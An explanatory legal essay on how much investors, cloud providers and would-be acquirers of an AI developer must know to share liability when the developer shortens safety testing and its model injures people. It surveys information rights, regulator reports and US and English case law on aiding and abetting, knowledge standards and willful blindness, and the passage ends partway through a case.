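# What investors, cloud providers and acquirers must know to be liable for unsafe AI development

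## Who funds, hosts and buys AI developers, and what they can learn

Secondary liability is legal responsibility for a wrong that someone else committed. Courts have applied it to banks that moved money for fraudsters and to suppliers that equipped lawbreakers. Artificial intelligence raises the same question of who else is responsible on a larger scale, because developers of advanced models can hardly work without other companies' money and computers, and some sell themselves to larger firms. If a developer behaves dangerously, the legal question is how much those other companies must have known to share responsibility.

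In a hypothetical case, a developer plans eight weeks of safety tests for a new model but stops after two when a competitor announces a launch date. The developer's largest investor has board papers with the new release schedule. Its cloud provider, which rents it computing power, has usage records showing that the test jobs ended abruptly. Lawyers for a technology company negotiating to buy the developer have access to an internal memo listing failures that nobody fixed. The model goes on sale and injures people. The developer is the primary wrongdoer, the party whose own conduct causes the harm. The investor, the cloud provider and the would-be buyer are its partners, a term that here also covers lenders. Each partner had some of the evidence, but perhaps none saw all of it.

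### What investors see

An investor buys shares or lends through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares on agreed terms. The investor and the company negotiate what the investor may see afterwards, and US venture lawyers commonly start from NVCA's *Investors’ Rights Agreement* (2025), a template from the National Venture Capital Association, the investors' trade body. Under the template, a major investor receives annual accounts within 180 days of the year's end, quarterly accounts within 45 days, and the board-approved budget. The investor may also visit the premises, examine the books and discuss the company's affairs with its officers.

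These clauses do not mention safety tests. An investor could still ask an officer about them, since a company's "affairs" is a broad term. But the company need not create new information in reply, and it may refuse access to anything it reasonably and in good faith considers a trade secret or confidential. That would usually include test results for an unreleased model.

An investor learns more if it has a director or an observer at board meetings. A director sees the board's papers and votes. An observer can't vote but, under the NVCA template, receives the same notices, minutes and other materials as the directors, although the company may exclude the observer to protect trade secrets or highly confidential information. In the invented case, an observer would probably learn the new release date but might never see the list of failures. Under the template, investors also waive their right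 as stockholders under Delaware law to inspect the company's books, and their contractual information rights end when the company lists its shares. After that, they get what the company files publicly.

Investors with very large stakes can have little formal power. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, applied for a stock market listing in October 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), one class of shares, held primarily by "strategic business partners", carries no votes except where the law requires them. The founders' company will hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose trustees have no financial interest will elect most of the board. Allocations, which sells services to investment funds, cites court disclosures reported in early 2025 that Google owned roughly 14% of Anthropic but had no votes, board seat or board observer.

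However, an investor can have more influence over a developer than its formal rights suggest, and still know little about the developer's decisions. *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, is the clearest record of both points. It reports that Microsoft was the largest investor in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, with over $13 billion committed, but had no right to appoint a director and held an observer's seat only from December 2023 to July 2024. When the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, Microsoft had no prior notice. Within days Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any OpenAI employee who wanted to join him, and by 21 November OpenAI had announced Altman's return.

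The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high level of "material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. The law firm Macfarlanes, in its account of the decision, points to internal documents in which Microsoft dealt regularly with OpenAI's senior management and used its influence as the largest investor. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided how to divide resources between research, safety work and commercial products. However, OpenAI had reason to stress its independence at that stage, and in a later submission it gave examples of how Microsoft had used its influence. A claimant would still need more evidence than the size of Microsoft's investment to show that Microsoft knew about a particular cut in testing.

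### What cloud providers see

The big cloud providers invest in AI developers, sell them computing power and compete with them. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the competition and consumer protection agency, examines three such relationships: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each with Anthropic. It draws on information the FTC obtained through compulsory orders. By the FTC's count, the three partnerships had brought in more than $20 billion of investment. The developers in turn committed to spend billions on computing power from their investors, which the staff called "circular spending".

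These deals gave cloud partners much more than financial information. FTC staff found contracts that gave them access to model specifications, development methods and the processes for testing and deploying models. At least one partnership let the companies place employees in each other's teams for most of their working time. One company described these employees as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one cloud partner could track its developer's customer numbers and weekly revenue. Some agreements gave the cloud partner's executives a right to be heard, or advance notice of important decisions. In one case the developer could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on the partner's cloud, so the partner would necessarily know the release date.

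Of all these channels, an engineer who works inside the developer is the most likely to reveal that a test was shortened. Usage records are weaker evidence because a provider can measure how much computing power a customer uses without knowing whether the customer is testing a model or training one. A sudden drop in use may only mean that the customer has moved its work elsewhere.

The study is a limited guide to what any one company knows. FTC staff were looking at competition and made no finding on whether anyone had broken the law. They also anonymized many of the terms, which is why so many findings concern "at least one" partnership. Their documents run only to September 2024.

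These sums have since grown. Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), compared with $8 billion in the FTC's table. Anthropic has committed to pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). It must pay whether or not it uses the computing capacity, but only as that capacity becomes available. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami's *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (2026) puts the company's total future leases for computing and infrastructure at $417 billion.

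The contracts attached to the filing tie finance and supply together even more closely. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes an arrangement in which the chipmaker Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash rent for its equipment. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, and Amazon's funding depends partly on computing capacity. A funder with such terms needs regular figures on sales and installed chips to know when to pay. The conditions Rijo reports concern revenue and hardware, and Anthropic blacked out the targets themselves along with much else. Customers also buy Anthropic's models through cloud providers, whose marketplaces supplied 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes. A provider that bills those customers can measure their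 use of the model and may hear their complaints before the developer does.

### What a buyer sees

A company that wants to buy a developer outright can see much of its business, but only for a short time. The seller opens a data room, an online archive of contracts, technical documents, and records of disputes and staff. The buyer's lawyers and engineers review it and send questions. This review is the core of due diligence, the investigation a party makes before and during a deal. The seller may decline to answer, but a refusal can lower the price or end the talks, so a buyer has more power to obtain information than an investor has under the venture template.

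Until the deal closes, competition law generally requires the buyer and the developer to run their businesses separately, so a buyer that found the memo in the invented case could make a repair a condition of closing but should not take over the release schedule. If the two companies compete, their lawyers often restrict sensitive files to a small "clean team", which can make it hard to say whether the buyer itself knew what a few of its advisers had read. After closing, the buyer controls the developer and can read everything and order any tests it likes.

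These relationships can overlap. Some of the companies in the FTC study had recognized internally that a cloud partner might acquire its developer. Others have licensed a developer's technology and hired its key staff without buying the company.

### Why owning shares is rarely enough

This information matters largely because shareholders are not automatically liable for what their companies do. A corporation is a legal person with its own debts, and under limited liability a shareholder can normally lose only what it paid for its shares. An investor that put $100 million into the developer in the invented case stands to lose only that amount, even if the injured users win a $1 billion judgment that the developer cannot pay.

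Limited liability makes capital cheaper because investors can spread their money over many companies without policing each one. Banks and trade creditors can protect themselves by charging more or asking for guarantees. People hurt by a product cannot bargain in this way, so limited liability shifts part of the cost of a risky business onto them and away from the people who profit from it. Secondary liability partly fills this gap.

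Delaware's corporation statute, which governs a large share of US companies, shields stockholders from the corporation's debts except where they are liable for their own conduct. A court can also "pierce the corporate veil" and treat owner and company as one, but it usually requires proof that the owner dominated the company and abused the corporate form, for instance to commit a fraud. A minority investor with no votes is unlikely to meet that test. Secondary liability depends instead on whether the investor itself assisted the wrong with the required state of mind. The best-known form is aiding and abetting, which means knowingly giving substantial assistance to another's wrong.

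A cloud provider that owns no shares does not need limited liability. It is protected by the more general rule that supplying a customer does not by itself make the supplier liable for the customer's wrongs. Claimants can overcome that rule in much the same way as limited liability, so a single question about knowledge can cover partners with very different contracts.

A partner that designs part of the product or takes over the testing may also owe users a duty of care of its own, and some statutes make controlling owners directly liable. These claims require the partner to have done more than pay, host or negotiate, so the ordinary partner's main legal risk is secondary liability.

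### "Unsafe" is not a legal wrong

If the developer broke no legal duty, its partners cannot be secondarily liable for assisting it, however alarming its conduct looks. English law has an equivalent rule for people who help a trustee misuse money. In *Byers v Saudi National Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court described a claim for dishonest assistance as "ancillary to the liability of the trustee". American claims for aiding and abetting also depend on a primary wrong.

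Cutting a test program from eight weeks to two is not in itself a wrong of this kind, so a claimant has to fit it into an existing category, most likely one of three.

- **Defective product.** The claimant argues that the model's design carried a foreseeable risk that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced, or that the developer failed to warn of a danger. Whether software counts as a "product" at all is still a contested point in American law.
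- **Negligence.** The claimant must show that the developer owed a duty of care, that it fell below the standard of a reasonable developer, and that the lapse caused the injury. If eight weeks of tests would have missed the fault as well, the claim fails on causation.
- **Breach of a statute.** A developer that tells customers it completed tests which it skipped may violate consumer protection law. A statute could also require the tests directly.

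The choice of claim against the developer also determines what the partner must have known. Suppose the developer advertised eight weeks of testing, but its board papers showed only two. An investor that had read both would know nearly all the facts of a deception. For a negligence claim, the same investor must have understood that two weeks fell short of reasonable care. Because there is little settled practice to compare the schedule with, the investor could know every fact about it and still honestly believe that the developer was being careful enough.

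### The degrees of knowledge

Lawyers classify a person's state of mind by how closely it connects to the wrong. The Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute adopted in 1962, provides the standard terms for American criminal law: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Civil courts use similar terms, but less consistently. The table adds willful blindness, which courts often treat as equal to knowledge, and strict liability, which applies regardless of what the person knew.

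| Degree | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, or intent | The partner wants the wrong to happen. | An investor makes its next payment conditional on the developer hiding failed tests from customers. |
| Actual knowledge | The partner is aware of the wrong itself; circumstantial evidence may prove it. | A cloud provider's managers read an email in which the developer admits publishing results for tests it never ran, and they keep supplying the launch. |
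| Willful blindness | The partner believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. | A buyer is almost sure that the developer faked its results and tells its lawyers to leave the test folder closed. |
| Recklessness | The partner consciously disregards a substantial and unjustified risk. | An investor understands that the shortened tests leave a serious chance of injury and pays for the release anyway. |
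| Constructive knowledge | A reasonable party in the same position would have known, whether or not this one did. | A cloud provider never reads the customer complaints in its own system, which would have made the fault obvious. |
| No knowledge required | The partner is liable whatever it knew. | A company merges with the developer and takes on its debts, including claims that no investigation could have uncovered. |

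The largest practical gap is between recklessness and constructive knowledge. To prove recklessness or any standard above it, a claimant must show something about what people at the partner company were thinking. To prove constructive knowledge, the claimant can point to the facts available to the partner and ask what a careful company would have concluded from them. A partner that was merely inattentive is therefore not liable under the upper four standards but could be liable under the lower two.

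### The Baden scale

English judges have divided the same range differently. In *Baden v Société Générale*, decided in 1983, liquidators of investment funds sued a bank that had moved about $4 million to Panama on a customer's instructions. Peter Gibson, the trial judge, found for the bank and in doing so set out five kinds of knowledge:

1. actual knowledge;
2. willfully shutting one's eyes to the obvious;
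3. willfully and recklessly failing to make the inquiries that an honest and reasonable person would make;
4. knowledge of circumstances that would indicate the facts to an honest and reasonable person;
5. knowledge of circumstances that would put an honest and reasonable person on inquiry.

The scale does not cover purpose or strict liability, but it usefully splits constructive knowledge into two steps. At step 4, the partner has enough information to recognize the wrong but fails to do so. At step 5, it has only a red flag, a fact that should prompt a careful party to ask further. An investor with both the board papers and the advertisement of eight weeks' testing is at step 4. An investor with only the board papers, which show an unexplained change of date, is at step 5 at most. Vaguer information may not count at all. According to an answer guide from Oxford University Press, a bank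 does not acquire knowledge merely by hearing rumors or disputed claims.

English courts came to hold people who assist a wrong liable only if their knowledge fell within the first three steps of the scale. Baughen explains in *A Question of Causation* that these three kinds of knowledge indicate dishonesty, which a claim for assistance seemed to require. The court in *Eagle Trust v SBC Securities*, reported in 1993, stated that constructive notice was not enough and that the helper's conduct must amount to a "want of probity", although a judge may infer knowledge if the defendant offers no evidence to the contrary. Two years later, the Privy Council in *Royal Brunei Airlines v Tan* made dishonesty the test for assistance and advised judges to stop using the scale in such cases.

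The five categories are still used in claims against people who receive trust property, where the question is whether they can keep it in good conscience. A post on the Enrichment mailing list, a forum for lawyers who work on restitution, cites leading textbooks that still describe the categories as useful in those claims. An AI developer's partners look more like helpers than recipients of trust money. Under the English rule for helpers, an investor that honestly failed to ask about the changed date would not be liable, even if any careful investor would have asked.

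## Aiding and abetting: knowledge combined with substantial help

American courts usually ask whether a helper knew of the wrong and gave it substantial assistance, not whether the helper was dishonest. Most start from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American case law by the American Law Institute. A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence or fraud, for which the victim can claim damages. Under section 876(b), which dates from 1979, a person is liable for another's tort if he "knows that the other's conduct constitutes a breach of duty" and gives substantial assistance or encouragement to that conduct.

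### The three elements

A claimant must first prove that the developer committed a tort. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the leading modern decision on aiding and abetting, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that merely agreeing to commit a tort is not itself a tort. A partner that backed a reckless release is therefore not liable under this rule if the release hurts nobody. The Restatement's official comments apply the rule to assistance with negligent acts as well as deliberate ones. This matters because a developer is more likely to test carelessly than to want its users injured.

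The partner must also have known that the developer's conduct broke a duty. A new release date in the partner's board papers would not prove that. A neighboring clause, section 876(c), does not require this knowledge when the partner's own conduct breaches a duty to the victim, but a partner that provides only funding or hosting will rarely owe the victim a duty.

Finally, the help must be substantial. The Restatement does not define "substantial," but its comments list five factors for courts to weigh. In 1983 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. added a sixth in *Halberstam v. Welch*, which is still the standard American authority.

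### The burglar's bookkeeper

Bernard Welch killed Michael Halberstam while burgling his house. Halberstam's estate sued Linda Hamilton, who lived with Welch. She was not there and knew nothing of the killing. But the couple had gone from modest means to a fortune in five years, and Welch had no job. He left the house most evenings, came back with antiques and jewelry, and melted down precious metal in a furnace in the garage. Hamilton kept the books. She took customers' checks in her own name and recorded the money that came in, but recorded no payments to suppliers.

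The court held Hamilton liable for Halberstam's death. Nobody proved that Welch had told her about the burglaries, but the judges inferred from the circumstances that she knew he was committing some kind of property crime, and violence was a foreseeable risk of that crime. The table lists the six factors, how they applied to her, and what each would mean for an AI developer's partner.

| Factor | Hamilton | An AI developer's partner |
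|---|---|---|
| Nature of the act | Burglary for profit needs someone to turn stolen goods into money. | Did the unsafe release depend on this partner's money or computers? |
| Amount of help | She did the accounts and handled payments for the whole business. | How much of the release did the partner fund or host? |
| Presence | She was absent from the burglary. | Did the partner's staff take part in the decision to cut the tests? |
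| Relationship | She lived with the burglar. | Is this a close, negotiated partnership or a standard customer account? |
| State of mind | She wanted the business to succeed. | What did the partner know about the tests, and did it want them cut? |
| Duration | She helped for years. | Did support continue after the partner learned of the problem? |

Hamilton was liable despite her absence because nearly everything else counted against her. The case also shows that a helper can be liable for worse harm than it expected. By the same reasoning, a partner that knowingly helped a developer hide failed tests could be liable for injuries it did not predict, if injuries of that kind were foreseeable.

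### Weaker links need stronger proof of intent

Courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, so a claimant with weak evidence of one needs stronger evidence of the other, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Taamneh*. A claimant who shows only slight or remote help needs better evidence that the defendant meant to assist the wrong, while a court may more readily infer that a defendant took part consciously if the help was direct and extraordinary.

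Suppose a cloud provider rents computers to thousands of customers on standard terms, including the developer. Even if one of the provider's managers had heard about the skipped tests, the claimant would need strong evidence that the provider wanted to help the developer skip them. Now suppose the provider's engineers worked with the developer's staff to draw up the shorter schedule and deleted the remaining test jobs. Their help relates directly to the wrong, and a jury could infer from it that they understood the wrong. However, knowledge is still required, no matter how substantial the help. Extraordinary help is evidence that the helper knew, and the defendant can rebut it by showing that it did not.

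### *Twitter v. Taamneh*: knowing about a bad customer

On January 1, 2017, a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under the Justice Against Sponsors of Terrorism Act (JASTA). This 2016 statute allows claims against anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". Congress named *Halberstam* as the framework for such claims. The complaint alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money, that their algorithms recommended its videos, and that they removed too few of its accounts.

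The Court unanimously rejected the claim. It accepted that ISIS had committed a wrong and that the companies knew they played some role in its activities. But Justice Thomas wrote that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and the complaint did not describe any. ISIS had used the platforms in the same way as billions of other people. The family did not allege that the gunman had used the platforms, or that ISIS had used them to plan the attack. Their remaining complaint was that the companies had failed to act, and the law seldom punishes a failure to act unless the defendant had a duty to do so. The Court was also concerned that the same allegations would have made the companies liable for every ISIS attack in the world.

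The family also claimed that Google, which shared advertising revenue with people who posted videos, had approved some videos from ISIS for revenue sharing. This claim failed because the complaint didn't say how much Google had paid, and the Court noted that it could have been as little as $50 to someone connected with ISIS.

Several of these reasons would help an AI developer's partner less than they helped Twitter. The large cloud partnerships are individually negotiated and worth billions of dollars, and at least one let the companies place staff in each other's teams. It is hard to call such a relationship "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent", as the U.S. Supreme Court described the link between the platforms and ISIS. The justices also left room for liability where a supplier provides routine services in an unusual way, citing an older case in which a drug distributor mailed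 unusually large amounts of morphine to an illegal operation.

The argument about failing to act is more useful to partners, especially cloud providers. A cloud provider that learns of the skipped tests and leaves its service running can say that it only failed to stop a customer, and the Court knew of no general duty on communication services to cut off customers who misuse them. The argument is weaker for an investor that makes a new payment after learning of the skipped tests, because the payment is a new act of help.

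### *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico*: knowing that some customers break the law

Two years later the Court applied the same principles to a supply chain. Mexico had sued seven American gun manufacturers and one distributor over weapons that reached its drug cartels. A federal statute gives the industry immunity from many such suits, as Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* explains. Mexico tried to avoid this immunity by arguing that the companies had aided and abetted dealers' illegal sales. On June 5, 2025 the Court ruled 9–0 that the complaint did not plausibly allege aiding and abetting, according to SCOTUSblog's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*.

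Justice Kagan, who wrote the opinion, had "little doubt" that some dealers sold guns illegally and that the manufacturers knew it, but that general knowledge was not enough for liability. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales or plausibly alleged that the manufacturers knew which dealers were supplying the cartels. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, which then supplied the dealers. In a passage reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), Kagan wrote that manufacturers do not become accomplices of independent retailers just by failing to make them obey the law. A claimant who cannot point to specific wrongs must show help so pervasive and systematic that it supports all of them.

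An investment fund with shares in thirty AI companies is in a similar position if it knows only that some of them probably cut corners on safety. A partner that deals directly with one developer is in a different position, because it knows whom it is helping and there is no distributor in between.

Justice Jackson, who agreed with the result, thought that Mexico was blaming the industry for practices that "legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit" (quoted in Howe (2025), *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers*). Her point may trouble AI claimants more, because a partner can make the same argument about a developer's short test schedule where no law or settled standard requires a given amount of safety testing.

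### *Cox v. Sony*: 163,148 notices

Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Record companies hired a firm to trace illegal music sharing, and over roughly two years the firm sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection that someone had apparently used to infringe copyright. Cox sent warnings, suspended accounts, and could end a subscriber's service after 13 notices under its policy. It ended service to only 32 subscribers for infringement, while cutting off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement that the notices identified.

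In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a provider is liable for contributing to copyright infringement only if it intends its service to be used for infringement. A jury had awarded the record companies $1 billion. An appeals court threw out the amount but upheld Cox's liability, reasoning that it is culpable to supply a product to someone known to use it for infringement. On March 25, 2026, all nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Thomas, writing for seven of them, said a copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and failing to act is not enough, however many notices the provider receives.

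Lower courts had long held defendants liable for copyright infringement if they knew of it and made a "material contribution" to it. The Supreme Court seemingly rejected that standard, according to *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026). The decision directly affects contributory infringement claims against AI companies' partners, such as the claims in the New York Times's suit against Microsoft and OpenAI. If courts applied the same rule to unsafe AI, a partner's knowledge would hardly matter. Money and computing power have many lawful uses, so only a partner that encouraged the unsafe conduct would be at risk.

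### Sotomayor's objection

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had ruled out too many grounds for liability. Earlier copyright decisions had expressly allowed for other rules of fault from the common law, which judges develop case by case, and aiding and abetting is one of them. Under the majority's approach, Sotomayor wrote, a provider could sell a connection without risking liability even to a customer who explains that his last provider cut him off for piracy.

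She also argued that internet providers that face no liability for what they know have little reason to keep a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. In 1998 Congress protected providers from copyright claims if they adopted and reasonably implemented such a policy, but a provider that faces no liability does not need this protection. Thomas answered that the 1998 law created defenses and did not make anyone liable.

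Sotomayor would have asked whether Cox intended to help infringers. On this view, a court can infer intent if the defendant went ahead knowing that the harmful result was certain or substantially certain. Someone who hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot a person with it has intentionally aided the shooting, even if he hoped nobody would die. Cox did not know enough for that inference. The notices it received identified a connection but not the person who was infringing, and one connection might serve a family, a hospital or thousands of customers of a smaller internet company.

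This version of the rule would leave AI partners more exposed than the majority's. A developer's investor or cloud provider knows the developer's identity, so it could not rely on the gap in knowledge that let Cox avoid liability. "Substantially certain" would still be hard to prove in a claim over injuries, because shorter tests make an accident more likely but few people at the partner would have thought one certain. The same evidence would more readily meet the standard in a claim over deception. If the partner knew that the developer was about to advertise tests it had never run, it knew that customers would read something false.

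### *Cisco v. Doe*: statutes that do not mention helpers

The rulings on Twitter and the gun makers were about how to apply a rule against aiding and abetting. If a court finds that a statute contains no such rule, the defendant's knowledge is irrelevant.

The leading example is *Central Bank of Denver* (1994). The bank was trustee for bonds that a public authority in Colorado had issued to pay for a land development. The terms required the land to be worth at least 160% of the debt. The bank received a warning that property values were falling and the appraisal was out of date, and its own appraiser thought the figures optimistic. It still agreed to postpone an independent review until months after a new bond issue had closed. The authority defaulted before the review was complete, and bondholders sued the bank for aiding securities fraud. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that section 10(b), the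 main antifraud provision of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, allows no private claim for aiding and abetting, because Congress did not mention aiding and abetting in that section.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied this reasoning to torture in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*, decided on June 23, 2026. Members of the Falun Gong religious movement alleged that Cisco, an American technology company, had designed a surveillance system that Chinese authorities used to find and persecute them. They also said that Cisco had marketed its products as useful for the campaign against Falun Gong, and that its engineers in California had kept improving the system for years. These allegations of knowing and tailored help are much stronger than those against Twitter or the gun makers.

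The claims failed anyway. The first relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that gives federal courts jurisdiction over some violations of international law. Justice Barrett, writing for six justices, held that courts may not create new rights to sue under it, which ruled out claims for aiding and abetting. The other claim, against two Cisco executives, relied on a 1991 statute that allows suits against a person who "subjects" someone to torture. Barrett held that this word does not cover helpers and that the statute's silence about aiding and abetting was "enough to settle the issue".

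The Court did not decide how much a helper must know, though the appeals court had held that knowing assistance was enough under international law. The Court also left the common-law test in section 876(b) unchanged.

*Cisco* matters for anyone drafting a federal law on AI safety. Suppose Congress required eight weeks of tests and allowed injured users to sue a developer that skipped them. If the law did not mention aiding and abetting, it would not let them sue an investor that had knowingly paid for the early release. Jackson and Sotomayor both objected that the majority had turned *Central Bank* into a test of "magic words", so a future court might accept other language that clearly covers helpers, but a careful drafter would mention aiding and abetting explicitly.

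Congress can close such a gap, and has done so before. In 1995 it authorized the SEC, the securities regulator, to sue people who knowingly aid securities fraud, and in 2010 it extended that authority to people who do so recklessly. Private investors still cannot bring these claims. Legislators writing an AI statute would also have to decide who may sue a helper and what the helper must have known.

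Even a statute that doesn't cover helpers could strengthen a claim against a partner under ordinary tort law, because courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as proof or evidence of negligence. An investor that knew the law required eight weeks of testing and knew the developer had stopped after two could hardly claim it thought the testing was adequate. This would not work if the federal statute displaced state tort claims, as Congress sometimes provides.

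### How far the federal rulings reach

*Taamneh* interpreted a terrorism statute, *Smith & Wesson* a gun statute, and *Cox* copyright law. Most people injured by an AI system would sue under state tort law, and each state's highest court has final authority over that law. Federal judges often hear such claims, as in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case involving Google, but they must apply the state's rule or predict what it would be.

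A state court hearing a case about physical injury would find *Taamneh* harder to set aside than *Cox*. *Cox* rests on earlier copyright cases and a comparison with patent law, so the court has little reason to follow it. In *Taamneh*, Thomas built the opinion largely from the common law, drawing on the Restatement and old state decisions. Defendants will quote his statement that "aids and abets" has the same core meaning in the terrorism statute "as elsewhere". Claimants will quote Jackson, who joined the opinion but cautioned that its common-law principles "do not necessarily translate to other contexts".

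*Taamneh* also has weaknesses as a guide. *For Better or Worse, the Supreme Court Rewrote JASTA* (Hoover, 2023) mainly criticizes the Court for replacing the test Congress had chosen with a vaguer one, and for relying on a body of federal case law that is not well developed. Hoover also notes that the family may have had no way to learn how much Google had paid ISIS, because the case ended before either side had to hand over documents. The Court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, an early request to end a lawsuit. Judges deciding such a motion assume that the claimant's factual allegations are true, but the allegations must still be specific enough. An injured user could find the size of an investment in public filings, but evidence of what the investor knew about the tests would mostly be inside the companies.

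State law varies widely. A claim for aiding fraud or a breach of trust may have four, five or six elements depending on the court, according to Business Law Today's *Civil Liability for Aiding and Abetting*. Ohio's Supreme Court said in 2012 that it had never recognized a claim under section 876, and the Texas Supreme Court said in 2017 that it had not decided whether Texas law allows a claim for aiding and abetting. Minnesota may go further than the federal courts. In *Witzman v. Lehrman* (1999), a suit against a trustee's accountants, its Supreme Court noted that when the main wrong is obvious, some courts treat a defendant with a long or close relationship to the wrongdoer as having constructive knowledge. When the wrong is less obvious, as a short test program probably would be, the helper must actually know of it.

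### Must the partner know of the specific wrong?

*Halberstam* required two kinds of awareness. The defendant, Hamilton, had to be "generally aware" of her role in an illegal activity, and she had to assist the wrong knowingly. Some federal courts later treated these as one requirement, but the U.S. Supreme Court separated them again in *Taamneh*. Twitter's general awareness that it played a part in ISIS's activities met the first requirement, but the second concerned Twitter's state of mind about its own actions and the wrongful conduct.

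Courts have not settled how specific that second kind of knowledge must be. Appeals courts had split on whether a defendant in a terrorism case had to help the attack itself or only the group behind it. In *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court focused on the attack but then qualified the rule. A helper need not know every detail of the plan, so someone who helps others break into a building can be liable if the intruders accidentally set fire to it with their torches. If the help is systematic enough, as Hamilton's was, it counts as help with every wrong the enterprise commits. Hoover thinks these exceptions could apply so widely that little of the rule is left, and points out that the Court never explained what counts as general awareness.

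Some state courts are stricter about knowledge. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), a California appeals court required actual knowledge of the specific wrong the defendant assisted. It was not enough to allege that the banks knew their customers were involved in "wrongful or illegal conduct."

An investor that has heard the developer tends to rush its tests knows too little under either approach, unless it is so involved in the business that it supports every release. No court would require it to know which fault would injure which user. The realistic dispute is over an investor that knows the developer cut the tests for this model and concealed the failures. That knowledge should be specific enough even for the California court, because it covers both the conduct and what makes it wrongful. The claimant has a much weaker case if the investor knows only about the cut tests.

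### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

American agency law generally treats a company as knowing what an employee or other agent knows if the information is material to that person's job. If a cloud provider's safety engineer learns that a developer has skipped its tests, the provider is therefore usually treated as knowing it too, even if the engineer never tells a manager. The provider probably would not be treated as knowing it if only a receptionist had overheard the news.

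As an exception, the company does not acquire an agent's knowledge if the agent owes someone else a duty to keep it secret from the company. This matters in AI deals because the company's engineers working inside the developer, or the lawyers on a buyer's clean team, may have signed confidentiality agreements that impose this duty. The wording of those agreements could decide whether the company "knew" what its own people had read.

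It is harder to decide what a company knows when several employees each know only a part. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the bank failed to report a customer's repeated cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, as the law required. The customer made each withdrawal by handing a teller several checks at once, each for less than $10,000. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rules and a second knew another, the bank knew both. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts. The federal appeals court in Boston upheld the instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff and should not escape a duty by doing so.

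Other courts have been reluctant to extend the idea of collective knowledge. In 2004 a federal appeals court refused to add up employees' states of mind in a securities fraud case, and looked instead for an individual who had made or approved the statement knowing it was false. In 2010 the appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected collective knowledge in a case about false claims for government money, because a company could then be liable for fraud even if no one there knew enough to realize anything was wrong. That standard comes close to constructive knowledge.

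Suppose an engineer at the cloud provider sees that the test jobs stopped after two weeks. A marketing colleague, who never speaks to the engineer, approves an advertisement for the model that promises eight weeks of tests. The provider knows the advertisement is false under the *Bank of New England* approach, but not under the stricter approach, because neither employee has put the two facts together. The stricter approach fits aiding and abetting better, since it is difficult to see how a company can consciously take part in a deception that nobody working there has noticed. Even the *Bank of New England* approach combines only the knowledge of one company's own people, so it would not allow a court to combine what the investor, the cloud provider and the buyer each knew.

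Hagemann and Grinstein argued in a 1997 article that courts and commentators had misread *Bank of New England* from the start. In their view, the conviction rests on the trial judge's further instruction to consider whether the bank had deliberately avoided learning about its duties. A cloud provider could be liable on the same basis if its managers kept the engineer and the marketing colleague apart so that nobody would compare the dates.

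## Willful blindness: choosing not to find out

Managers may not know that their company's advertisement is false because they kept an engineer and a marketing colleague apart so that nobody would compare the dates. If the law required actual knowledge in the strictest sense, any partner could escape liability by arranging not to hear bad news. American criminal courts have therefore long treated some deliberate ignorance as knowledge. They call it willful blindness, conscious avoidance or deliberate ignorance, and the second step of the Baden scale describes much the same thing.

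### The car from Tijuana

The best-known American case began in a bar in Tijuana, Mexico. By their own account, a man named Jewell and his friend met a stranger there who called himself Ray and offered to sell them marijuana. When they declined, Ray offered $100 to drive a car across the border. The friend refused because the offer didn't sound right, but Jewell accepted. He looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, where he noticed an empty space but didn't investigate it. Customs officers found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment behind the trunk. An agent testified that Jewell had admitted thinking there was probably something illegal in the car, but had assumed the border officers wouldn't find anything because he hadn't.

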